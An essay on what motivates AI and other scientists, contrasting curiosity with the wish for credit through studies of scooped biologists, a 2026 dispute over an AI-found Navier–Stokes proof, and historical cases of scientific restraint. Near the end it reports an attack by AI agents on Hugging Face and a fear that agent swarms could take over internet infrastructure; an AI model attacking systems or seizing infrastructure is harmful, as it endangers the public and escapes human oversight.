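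Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, left after seven years to work on continual learning, or building models that keep learning after their training ends. According to the *Financial Times* report *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, OpenAI had rejected his requests for computing power and staff, and he had reached a stand-off with Pachocki, the chief scientist, who favoured the existing design of language models. The report, based on conversations with ten current and former employees, describes OpenAI moving resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT and names two others who left over the change.

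An economic theory inspired by Stern's results predicts this kind of conflict. In 2008 Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein modelled a line of research that earns money only after many stages. In their model, a university lets scientists pursue whatever approach they like, while a company can order them to take the most profitable one. To compensate scientists for this loss of freedom, the company must add (1 − α)z to the salary, where α is the chance that a scientist would have chosen the profitable approach anyway and z is the extra pay that would make up for having to work on something else. In the early stages, when success is far off, the lower salaries make it worth leaving scientists free to choose. Near the end, salaries are tiny compared with the value of the product, so taking control is more profitable.

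OpenAI's history looks somewhat like this, since it began as a research laboratory and now has an extremely valuable product to defend. The formula also shows when a company can employ curious researchers cheaply. If z is $200,000, a researcher who would choose the profitable approach nine times out of ten needs only $20,000 extra to accept orders, while one who would choose it one time in five needs $160,000. A company that has bet on large language models can therefore keep people who find them fascinating at little extra cost. People like Tworek, who are more curious about other approaches, have the most reason to leave.

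Researchers who leave for freedom still need chips, and to buy chips they usually need investors. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, was seeking €500 million within weeks of his announcement, according to Fortune (2025). Murati raised $2 billion. Amodei took some of OpenAI's best researchers with him when he left to start Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. A researcher who quits because he hates being told what to do can, a year later, be running a company that has to hire, raise money and release products before its rivals. AMI Labs may add less to the race than Anthropic did because it is trying a different approach, but the larger companies can copy that approach if it works.

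### Limits on publication

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former staff, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that one researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers today. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other language models, in 2017.

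If AI researchers resembled Stern's biologists, rules like these should have made DeepMind a less attractive employer at any given salary. Zeki, a recruitment data company, found that DeepMind was losing people, and its researchers suggested that the stricter rules might be one reason. But according to Fortune (2026), 25% of those who left in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep the methods behind their best models secret. Anthropic publishes a good deal of safety research, so some of those who moved there may have gained freedom to publish. But people who wanted above all to share their work on frontier models were unlikely to choose either company.

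DeepMind had other troubles at the same time. Fortune (2026) described missed deadlines and staff burnout there in August, and judged that Google's models were no longer competitive with the best American ones. Researchers might leave a laboratory that is falling behind because the exciting work is elsewhere, its shares look less promising, or they are exhausted. Each case would appear in Zeki's figures as a departure.

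The evidence that staff left over publication is more direct at OpenAI. The economist Tom Cunningham left in 2025 after telling colleagues that his team was caught between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. *Former OpenAI employees say they left because the company was ‘too restrictive’*, a summary of a *Wired* report, says at least two employees resigned because of restrictions on research, and that OpenAI had grown reluctant to release work on AI's economic downsides. OpenAI denies suppressing research and says it has expanded its economic work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Miles Brundage, who led policy research there, also spoke of limits on publishing when he left in 2024.

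These people studied how AI affects the economy and society. They complained that the company did not want the public to hear some of their findings, which is a complaint about honesty more than lost enjoyment. Their departures are some of the best evidence that researchers will leave a frontier laboratory over publication, but we can learn very little from them about the people who train the models. Many of those who train models may be like the students who would give up publishing without extra pay, as long as they could see the results themselves.

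### Wealth and computing power

A dollar matters less to someone who already has millions, so the sums AI researchers turn down make their sacrifices look larger than they are. Economists often assume, as a rough approximation, that every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. On that assumption, a researcher with $50 million who refuses another $10 million gives up about as much satisfaction as a biologist who accepts a sixth less in lifetime earnings. The biologist's choice is just as good a sign of what he cares about, though it would never make the news.

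Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, is an extreme case. Google paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his team from the startup Character.ai, and in June 2026 he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI (Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026)). He almost certainly didn't need the salary. A rich researcher's moves are therefore better evidence about motives other than money, but he could still be moving to solve a problem, to be first to AGI or to work with old friends.

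Recognition may also motivate people less once they have it. John Jumper, who had led the AlphaFold team and shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left Google for Anthropic that summer. If a prize satisfies the wish for recognition, curiosity is a likelier explanation for such a move, although some people want a second prize more than they wanted the first.

Computing power is the hardest of these rewards to interpret, because both curious researchers and ambitious ones want it. Stern could separate salary from permission to publish because some employers offered one without the other. The frontier laboratories offer high pay, valuable shares, famous colleagues and huge numbers of chips together, so a researcher's decision to join one doesn't show which of these they wanted.

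Universities lack the chips that frontier laboratories have. If one opened a large cluster to any good researcher at an academic salary, the number of people who left the laboratories to use it would soon show how many were there mainly for the computing power.

### Interesting work and dangerous work

A researcher who accepts less money for a job with more freedom most likely does so because he finds the work more interesting. That work need not be dangerous. The biologists in Stern's study wanted to continue their own projects and publish them. LeCun left Meta for an approach that most of the industry had neglected, and Tworek left OpenAI because it would not give him enough people and chips for his own idea.

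Some researchers do move towards the work that worries people most. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left in July 2026 and was reportedly rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, or AI systems that help to build better ones. She said she left because being a co-founder was harming her health and she wanted a more focused role, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Her move doesn't show that she would have turned down an equally absorbing job on something safer, though she may well find self-improving AI fascinating.

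To test Oppenheimer's remark, someone would have to offer frontier researchers a different problem to work on. A foundation could give them the same chips, equally good colleagues and complete freedom to study, say, the biology of ageing, for 20% less than they earn now. Those who accepted would show that a more interesting problem could draw them away from the race to build AGI. Those who refused might be attached to the money, to AGI itself or to the hope of getting there first. Raising the offer to match their current pay would help show whether money was the reason.

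## Curiosity and the wish to be first

A scientist who badly wants to know an answer and one who badly wants credit for finding it may both pick an important problem and work late on it. They will probably behave differently when a rival gets close, because only one team can be first.

### Why scientists fight over credit

In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), Robert Merton asked why scientists quarrel so often about who found something first. Newton fought Leibniz over the calculus, and many lesser scientists fought over much smaller things. Merton thought vanity could not fully explain these disputes, because modest people fought too, and bystanders with nothing to gain often fought on their behalf. Long after Henry Cavendish and James Watt had died, their admirers were still arguing over which man had first shown that water is a compound.

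Merton argued that the scientific community prizes originality and rewards it with recognition. Once scientists publish a discovery, anyone may use it, and their property rights are "whittled down to just this one", the acknowledgement that they produced it. Someone who takes the credit takes the only right they have left, so onlookers react as they would to a theft. Scientists also learn to value humility, which makes many of them ashamed of caring about credit. Merton quoted Darwin, who wrote to a friend, "I rather hate the idea of writing for priority", but admitted that he would be vexed if someone else published his theory first.

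If Merton was right, people who enter science out of pure curiosity will learn to want priority, because their jobs and grants depend on it. After twenty years, they may be unable to say which of the two motivates them.

In *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994), the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained why it can make sense to pay scientists for being first. A university can't easily tell whether a scientist who found nothing was lazy or unlucky, so it is hard to pay for effort, but it can see who published first. Rewarding the first to publish also gets discoveries into the open quickly, because a secret discovery earns no credit. A second team that finds the same thing gets little reward because it adds little to what the world knows. The drawback is that several teams may hurry through the same work, and the losers may have almost nothing to show for years of effort.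 Dasgupta and David thought that a fixed salary, for teaching for example, helps make this risk bearable.

Their argument doesn't require anyone to be curious. A scientist who found research dull would still have a reason to race.

### What it costs to come second

The reward for being first is hard to measure because a scientist who loses a race often drops the project without telling anyone. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, avoided this problem by studying structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals expect these scientists to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before they publish. The archive normally keeps a structure confidential until the paper comes out, so two teams can deposit structures of the same protein without knowing about each other.

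Hill and Stein searched the archive for such pairs. They counted a team as "scooped" if a rival's structure became public first, but only after the team had deposited its own. The scooped team had therefore nearly finished and could not have copied the winner. When two teams finish so close together, luck must often decide who wins, so the comparison is fairly unbiased, although the better team probably still wins a little more often.

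Scooped teams received 21% fewer citations. In their 2023 draft, Hill and Stein estimated that being scooped reduced a team's chance of publishing at all by only 2.6% and its chance of reaching a top journal by 20%. An early version of the study also found that scooped scientists published as many papers over the next five years as the winners did but received fewer citations, and that low-status teams lost more citations than famous ones.

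In these races, the loser's paper gets about 79 citations for every 100 the winner's gets. The winner therefore takes 56% of the total, whereas economic theories of priority often assume that the winner takes everything. This figure applies only to teams that had nearly finished. A team a year behind when its rival publishes may lose far more, and it would not appear in the data if it gave up.

Scientists expect being scooped to be much worse than it is. Structural biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein guessed that a scooped project would get 59% fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine of Northwestern University's business school. That is nearly three times the real penalty. The biologists may have been thinking of the worst cases they had heard of, or counting the humiliation as well as the lost citations.

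### Faster and worse

The fear of losing affects the quality of the work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) presents a model in which scientists first decide whether to take on a project and then how long to let it mature. More time improves the result but gives a rival more time to publish. The most promising projects attract the most scientists, so the scientists working on them have the most reason to hurry. The model predicts that scientists will do their most rushed and poorest work on the most important problems.

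A toy example shows how much scientists' beliefs about being scooped matter. Suppose another month of work would bring a paper on a protein structure 5% more citations, but a rival might publish during that month. If being scooped reduces a paper's citations by 21%, the extra month is worth taking as long as the chance of being scooped is below about 23%. A scientist who believes the loss is 59% will publish without further work once that chance passes 8%. A scientist who cares only about the protein will take the extra month in either case.

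The Protein Data Bank is unusually good for testing this model. As Clancy explains in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, scientists report when they took their sample to a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays, so Hill and Stein could see when a team collected its data and whether others were working on the same protein. They combined the archive's standard measures of how sharp each structure is and how well it matches the data into a quality index, and judged each protein's promise from what was known before anyone had solved its structure.

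The results agreed with the model. More promising proteins attracted more competition, and scientists finished work on them faster and to a lower standard. Kellogg Insight reports that scientists in the most competitive races deposited their structures two months sooner than those working on lower-priority proteins. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

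Important proteins might be harder to solve, which would also lower the quality of the work. To check, Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs give them less reason to care about publishing first, mainly those in large publicly funded consortia that solve structures for everyone to use. If difficulty were the whole explanation, these scientists should have done equally poor work on the promising proteins. But the link between a protein's promise and hurried, poor work was weaker among them.

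This comparison is the best available evidence that wanting credit makes scientists work faster, apart from their interest in the subject. But the consortium scientists also have different equipment, and someone who solves proteins from a long list may be less excited about any one of them than a professor who has studied it for a decade. Excitement could explain some of the professor's speed, but it less easily explains the lower quality of the professor's work, because someone fascinated by a protein should want a sharp picture of it.

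The consortium scientists still solved structures, so the work does not stop when being first matters less. But they were paid and told to do it, so this doesn't show that curiosity kept them going.

### Waiting for a rival's answer

Hill and Stein's work suggests a way to turn the thought experiment about a competitor who publishes tomorrow into a real test. An experimenter could tell scientists that a rival will publish the answer in a month, and see whether they rush to finish or move on to something else.

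Impatience complicates the test a little. Curious people may hurry because they can't bear not knowing, but they would hurry even without a rival, and news that the answer is coming should calm them. The bigger complication is that this news is also evidence that the problem can be solved. Bethe joined the hydrogen bomb project full time once he learned that the bomb was possible, and a mathematician may return to an abandoned problem for the same reason. A good test would use a problem that everyone already knew could be solved.

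Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of a famous problem about fluids, comes close to the ideal of the curious scientist. When OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026, he said he was "thrilled that the problem was solved", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). He had won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 1978, which also made it easier for him to be generous than it would have been for a postdoc.

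### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know since the 1930s whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer, as one of its seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it.

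Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent about a year on related problems with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They collaborated privately, without either employer's involvement, and used AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Their strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whom Buckmaster credited with the basic idea. On 15 August they proved blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, again with a smooth outside force. A computer check confirmed the proof a week later, and they began rewriting it in a form people could read.

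OpenAI writes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems. "Inspired by these rumors", and by the performance of a new model it had been training since 28 August, the company set AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents first solved a version of the Euler problem without an outside force. OpenAI then moved more of them to Navier–Stokes, and a group of about 10,000 found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the effort began.

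On 3 September, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI that he and Alpöge would shortly post results. Three days later he spoke to the company and learned of its proof. By his account, OpenAI first showed him a prompt containing little more than the problem, and admitted only during the call that a whole team had worked on it, starting after news of his work reached the company. He says OpenAI offered to publish a day after he and Alpöge posted their Euler result, or to let him write up the Navier–Stokes proof without Alpöge. Buckmaster refused both offers. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, quotes his claim that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI found it "so annoying" that Alpöge worked at Anthropic.

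OpenAI gives a more favourable account of the conversations. It says it believed the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, so it offered to publish at the same time and recognise their priority in a joint announcement. It recognises their priority on the Euler problem with an outside force, and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. OpenAI could not at first rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It has also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Popular AI (2026) notes in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* that there is no proof the pair's private work helped to train the model.

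Buckmaster and Alpöge had wanted to spend weeks on their papers, but they rushed to publish on 8 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI, and Buckmaster apologised that the Euler paper was "AI slop". This closely matches what Hill and Stein's model predicts, because the pair were willing to wait until they learned they had a competitor. They had already checked the proof by computer, so the rush made it harder to read but didn't affect its correctness.

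It would be unfair to say they cared only about credit. They could reasonably have feared that if they published second, people would think they had copied OpenAI. They also held back a paper on a variant of the Navier–Stokes equations because the computer check of the proof had not finished. However, Buckmaster mentioned the result in a statement that day, which could help them claim it later.

### What OpenAI wanted

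Both sides agree that OpenAI began after it heard the rumour. A company that only wanted to know whether fluids can blow up could have waited a few weeks and read someone else's proof for free. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that OpenAI put its spending in the "millions of dollars". Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that the text its agents wrote across all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public prices of OpenAI's best released model, although the company's own costs were presumably lower. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the $1 million prize, which is less than it says it spent.

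According to Willison, OpenAI saw an opportunity to show how powerful its latest model was. OpenAI similarly describes its goal as reporting on the progress of its models. A demonstration like this can attract customers, investors and new staff, and it is more valuable if a competitor has not just given the same one. Buckmaster says the company was willing to give a university mathematician a good deal of credit but did not want an Anthropic employee's name on the paper. If that is accurate, it looks more like commercial rivalry than a scientist's wish for priority.

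However, a rival's proof could not have shown whether OpenAI's own new model could solve the problem, and the researchers who had just trained it may have been desperate to find out. The rumour gave them reason to think the attempt was worth making. Willison borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, that a mere rumour of a software bug is now enough to help people find it. Curiosity about the model could explain why OpenAI ran the experiment, but not why the company announced the result within three days of getting it, or why Alpöge's employer should have mattered.

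OpenAI was also racing against a result that did not exist, since nobody had solved two Millennium problems. Two people had solved a related problem in their own time, without Anthropic's official involvement. As with the biologists who overestimated the harm of being scooped, a company's mistaken beliefs about its rivals can determine how fast it works.

The dispute is much weaker evidence about why OpenAI builds frontier models. The company was already training this one when it heard the rumour, and several days of work on mathematics problems is a small part of what it does. The decision to launch the effort also doesn't show what individual employees felt. Some may have wanted to beat Anthropic and others to understand vortices, and the agents would have run the same way in either case.

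### The Fields medallists' declaration

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by using such problems as a benchmark. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that someone had found new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until students could learn them. The medallists called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They complained that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new ideas or cite the people whose work they build on.

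This complaint is about pursuing the prize without the curiosity that used to come with it. For most of history, a person had to understand a great problem to become famous for solving it, so it hardly mattered whether they wanted the fame or the understanding. A company with 10,000 AI agents can now become famous for a solution that it leaves others to understand.

The medallists have their own interests here, because they earned the field's highest honours largely by solving hard problems, and those honours may look less impressive if a machine can do the same in 88 hours. But they are also the mathematicians who least need more recognition. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) counted more than 7,000 signatures within a week. As in Merton's examples, many people with no discovery of their own at stake thought something unfair had happened.

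Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied on the same site that the objections "will not age well". Nguyen agreed that the value of mathematics is in understanding, but pointed out that mathematicians already rely on proofs too long for any one person to absorb, and that a community can learn to interpret an AI's proof as it does a human's. That may well be true, but it requires people willing to interpret the proofs, and scientists get little credit for such work. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes to change this by rewarding a "motivated explanation" of a result much as mathematicians have rewarded the first proof. The proposal assumes that credit influences what mathematicians work on, since if they cared only about understanding, they would already be writing the explanations.

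### Finding it for oneself

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), another Fields medallist, objects that many mathematicians, himself included, do not treat problems mainly as a means to understanding. Some seek understanding because it helps them solve problems, and Gowers doesn't want them told that their temperament is wrong.

People who love solving problems might fail the test of the rival's answer even if they did not care about status, because they would rush to finish before someone else published the solution and took away the pleasure of finding it.

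Gowers gives an example of this pleasure from his childhood. When he was about 11, he heard of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no two whole-number cubes add up to a third cube, and that the same is true of all higher powers. He started with cubes, not knowing that Euler had settled that case more than 200 years earlier. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between these are 12, 18 and 24, and the next row is 6 and 6. He found that fourth powers end in a row of 24s, and that *n*th powers end in a row of *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*.

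None of this was new or brought Gowers any credit, but he remembers "happy hours" of it. He warns that he has partly reconstructed the story from faint memories half a century old. He had also set out to prove one of the world's most famous unsolved problems, and may have imagined being recognized for it. But he kept playing with the numbers long after they had stopped looking like a proof.

Some adults work this way too. Henry Cavendish, whose admirers fought hard for his priority, left much of his research on electricity unpublished. James Clerk Maxwell edited the papers in 1879, nearly seventy years after Cavendish's death, and found results that scientists had since named after other people. Cavendish was one of the richest men in England and did not need a job, so he could do without recognition more easily than most scientists.

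In a report on an earlier declaration about AI, the University of Edinburgh's School of Social and Political Science quotes a mathematician who compares mathematical ideas to children and prefers to ponder them without AI. Refusing a tool that might produce the answer sooner makes sense for someone who wants to do the thinking, but very little sense for someone who wants to be first, at least while everyone else is using it.

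AI that does research itself may take away the problems that people like this enjoy. Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that tried to teach computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models have now learned to prove interesting theorems without the group's insights, and he writes that one of the main motivations for its work has disappeared. He still thinks it is worth studying how humans prove theorems. A person who loves solving mathematical problems might therefore prefer slower progress in AI, unlike someone who loves the problem of building it.

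### Telling the solver from the status-seeker

Curiosity and the wish to be first should be distinguishable when a rival solves a problem and never tells anyone. People who wanted to solve it themselves have lost nothing and can carry on happily, even if they finish second without knowing it. The scooped biologists Hill and Stein studied had already solved their proteins when the rival's paper appeared, so they had that pleasure but lost recognition. A survey asking such teams how disappointed they were, and whether they would have minded if nobody else had ever found out, would reveal a good deal about whether they had wanted the pleasure of solving or the recognition.

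A change in the rules of credit could also help show why scientists rush. In 2018 the journal *PLOS Biology* announced that it would consider papers from scientists who had been beaten to a result by up to six months. If many journals did the same and scientists in competitive fields slowed down, they had probably been rushing for credit. Scientists who wanted to find the answer before reading it elsewhere would have no reason to slow down, because a rival's paper could still reveal it first.

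For AI, the most direct experiment would be to offer researchers a choice between two equally interesting projects with the same pay and computing power, one of which they could never put their names to. Frontier laboratories already run a rough version of this, since they keep many of their best methods secret and still find people to invent them. Those researchers give up public credit but still get some recognition, because their colleagues know what they did and, in a field where people change employers often, their next employer probably does too.

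## Scientists who refused, stopped or asked for a slowdown

Some scientists have given up technically sweet problems because of where the work might lead. One physicist left Los Alamos, and groups of biologists have called on their whole field not to do certain tempting experiments. Nobody knows how common such restraint is, because a researcher who quietly drops a dangerous idea leaves no record.

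### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was working in Warsaw in early 1939 when he realised that splitting uranium atoms might make a bomb possible. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that he first tried to put the idea out of his mind. He moved to Liverpool that spring, and later took the idea up because he feared that Germany would build the bomb and thought that only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using it. He joined the British team at Los Alamos early in 1944.

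Rotblat recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its own bomb project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going, so his example could not influence them.

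Rotblat also tried to explain why others who shared his doubts had stayed. The reason they gave most often was "pure and simple scientific curiosity", a strong wish to find out whether the calculations were right. These scientists thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared that leaving would harm their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no such scruples and were content to let other people decide.

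This is good support for Oppenheimer's claim that physicists at Los Alamos built first and argued later because the work attracted them. It also weakens the explanation that they were simply fighting a war. Many had joined out of fear of a German bomb, but they carried on after Germany surrendered, two months before the first test, although Japan was still fighting. But Rotblat was writing four decades later, when Oppenheimer's phrase was already famous. Since he had kept his own reasons quiet in 1944, he probably heard most of these explanations after the war, when curiosity may have been easier to admit to than ambition.

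### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that can live in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg consulted colleagues, found he could not rule out the danger, and postponed the experiment.

Within two years, other scientists had found an easier way to combine DNA from different species, and many laboratories wanted to use it. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the kinds of experiment that most worried the group. They admitted that they had little evidence of actual harm and that waiting would delay worthwhile research. As far as anyone knows, researchers everywhere complied.

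The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with a set of rules. Riskier experiments required stricter precautions, and a few remained off limits. The scientists agreed partly out of conscience, but also because lawyers at the meeting warned that they could be liable for accidents, and because many feared that politicians would write harsher rules if they did nothing. The dangers they feared never appeared, and the American authorities later relaxed the rules.

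These biologists argued about the experiments before doing them, the reverse of what Oppenheimer described. But they gave up much less than Rotblat's colleagues would have, because they had to wait only a few months and most of the discoveries in their field still lay ahead.

### Mirror life

The scientists who warned about mirror life in December 2024 came closer to asking researchers to give up a project permanently. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Building one would be a major achievement and might reveal something about how life began.

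In the journal *Science*, 38 researchers argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that they would be safe. They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would fail to recognise the bacteria, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack them. They also asked funders not to support attempts to create them. The synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, one of the 38, gave up her own work towards a mirror cell.

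Adamala's decision is better evidence that scientists can resist an attractive problem than a warning from someone who had never wanted to work on it. But the researchers thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so none of them had a workable design. Most of Oppenheimer's committee had also renounced the hydrogen bomb in 1949, when its design was poor, and Oppenheimer dropped his own opposition after a better design appeared.

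### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Three years earlier, the organisers of an international summit had declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with edited embryos until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines forbade starting such a pregnancy. In 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, finding that he had broken the rules in pursuit of fame and profit.

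He Jiankui's case shows that one determined person can defeat a norm that almost everyone else respects. It is less convincing as an example of technical sweetness. The editing tool already existed, many other laboratories could have tried the same thing, and geneticists criticised the work as crude. He also hired a publicist and recorded videos to announce the births, which suggests that he cared a great deal about recognition.

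He Jiankui could have satisfied most of his scientific curiosity by studying edited embryos in the laboratory, without starting a pregnancy. A pregnancy could answer one further question, whether the children would be healthy, but it was the only way for him to become the first person to produce a gene-edited baby.

### When restraint worked

Rotblat, Berg and Adamala all had other interesting problems to turn to, so they could give up one project and still enjoy research. Rotblat went on to study the medical uses of radiation. Berg's group had many other experiments that the 1974 letter did not cover, and chemists can still make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. But having alternatives does not guarantee restraint, since He Jiankui also had them and went ahead anyway.

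The biologists who paused in 1974 were protecting themselves as well as the public, because the people in their own laboratories were the most likely to catch something from an escaped bacterium. A mirror bacterium could threaten its makers as well as everyone else. Building the bomb and editing babies' genes put other people at risk, and most of the bomb's makers stayed, while He Jiankui went ahead. These cases might suggest that scientists stop mainly to protect themselves, but some of the people building AI keep going even though they think it could kill them too.

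Some scientists held back even when success was close. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project about seven months before the first atomic test, and the biologists who called for a pause on certain recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 could have done some of them almost immediately.

In all the cases of restraint, though, the scientists who stopped had no rival to fear. Rotblat's rival had just dropped out. Berg's competitors signed the letter with him, including the two scientists who had developed the easier method, so none of them fell behind by waiting. Only a few small groups were researching mirror life, and they had no product to sell. The cases are few and all famous, so this could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if rivalry is harder to resist than curiosity.

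Berg doubted that the Asilomar meeting would be easy to repeat. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, he pointed out that most of the scientists involved had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many biologists by then worked for companies with commercial interests to protect.

### Calls for a slowdown in AI

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading company paused. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.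 The signers included some of the people running those companies, among them Amodei and Pachocki.

Pachocki went further in an essay published in early September, which *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. He expected AI to drive more and more of its own development, and thought nobody was ready for the consequences. He wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but that broader measures were necessary too.

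The essay also describes a night in mid-2023, when Pachocki and a colleague had just seen the first results that convinced them they could scale up reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. They spent the night at the office, trying to take in that machines would become smarter than people within their lifetimes and wondering how to alert everyone. OpenAI still went on to build the models. As at the Princeton meeting of 1951, people who understood a technical idea had just seen that it would work, but Dean remembered enthusiasm at Princeton, while Pachocki remembers something closer to alarm.

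Pachocki was recalling this three years later, in an essay urging caution, and he may have forgotten some of the excitement. If his memory is right, though, the scientists' failure was different from the one Oppenheimer described, because they argued with themselves before they built the technology and went ahead anyway.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, the day OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He was 27, had previously worked at OpenAI, and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself. He thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call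 it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide on their own to develop such systems.

According to Stanciuc, Coxon said his colleagues see the dangers clearly but continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

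Resigning cost Coxon money. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still has shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" among his colleagues about rivals, namely OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pressing on.

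That last observation complicates his account, because people who exaggerate the threat from rivals may be using it to excuse something they want to do for other reasons, such as curiosity, ambition or money. Someone who loves the work also has a motive to believe that a competitor is close behind.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

A few days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, with greater abilities but no better intentions, could take over much of the internet's infrastructure.

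He proposed three steps but did not want training to halt. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access its employees have, so that the evaluators could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what other companies did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

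Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The slowdown he describes would still give his researchers fascinating work to satisfy their curiosity, as the 1974 pause did for Berg's researchers.

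Amodei explains his career in terms of benefit to others. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived an early cancer. Neither reason is about the pleasure of discovery, although a chief executive writing for the public would probably not emphasize that motive.

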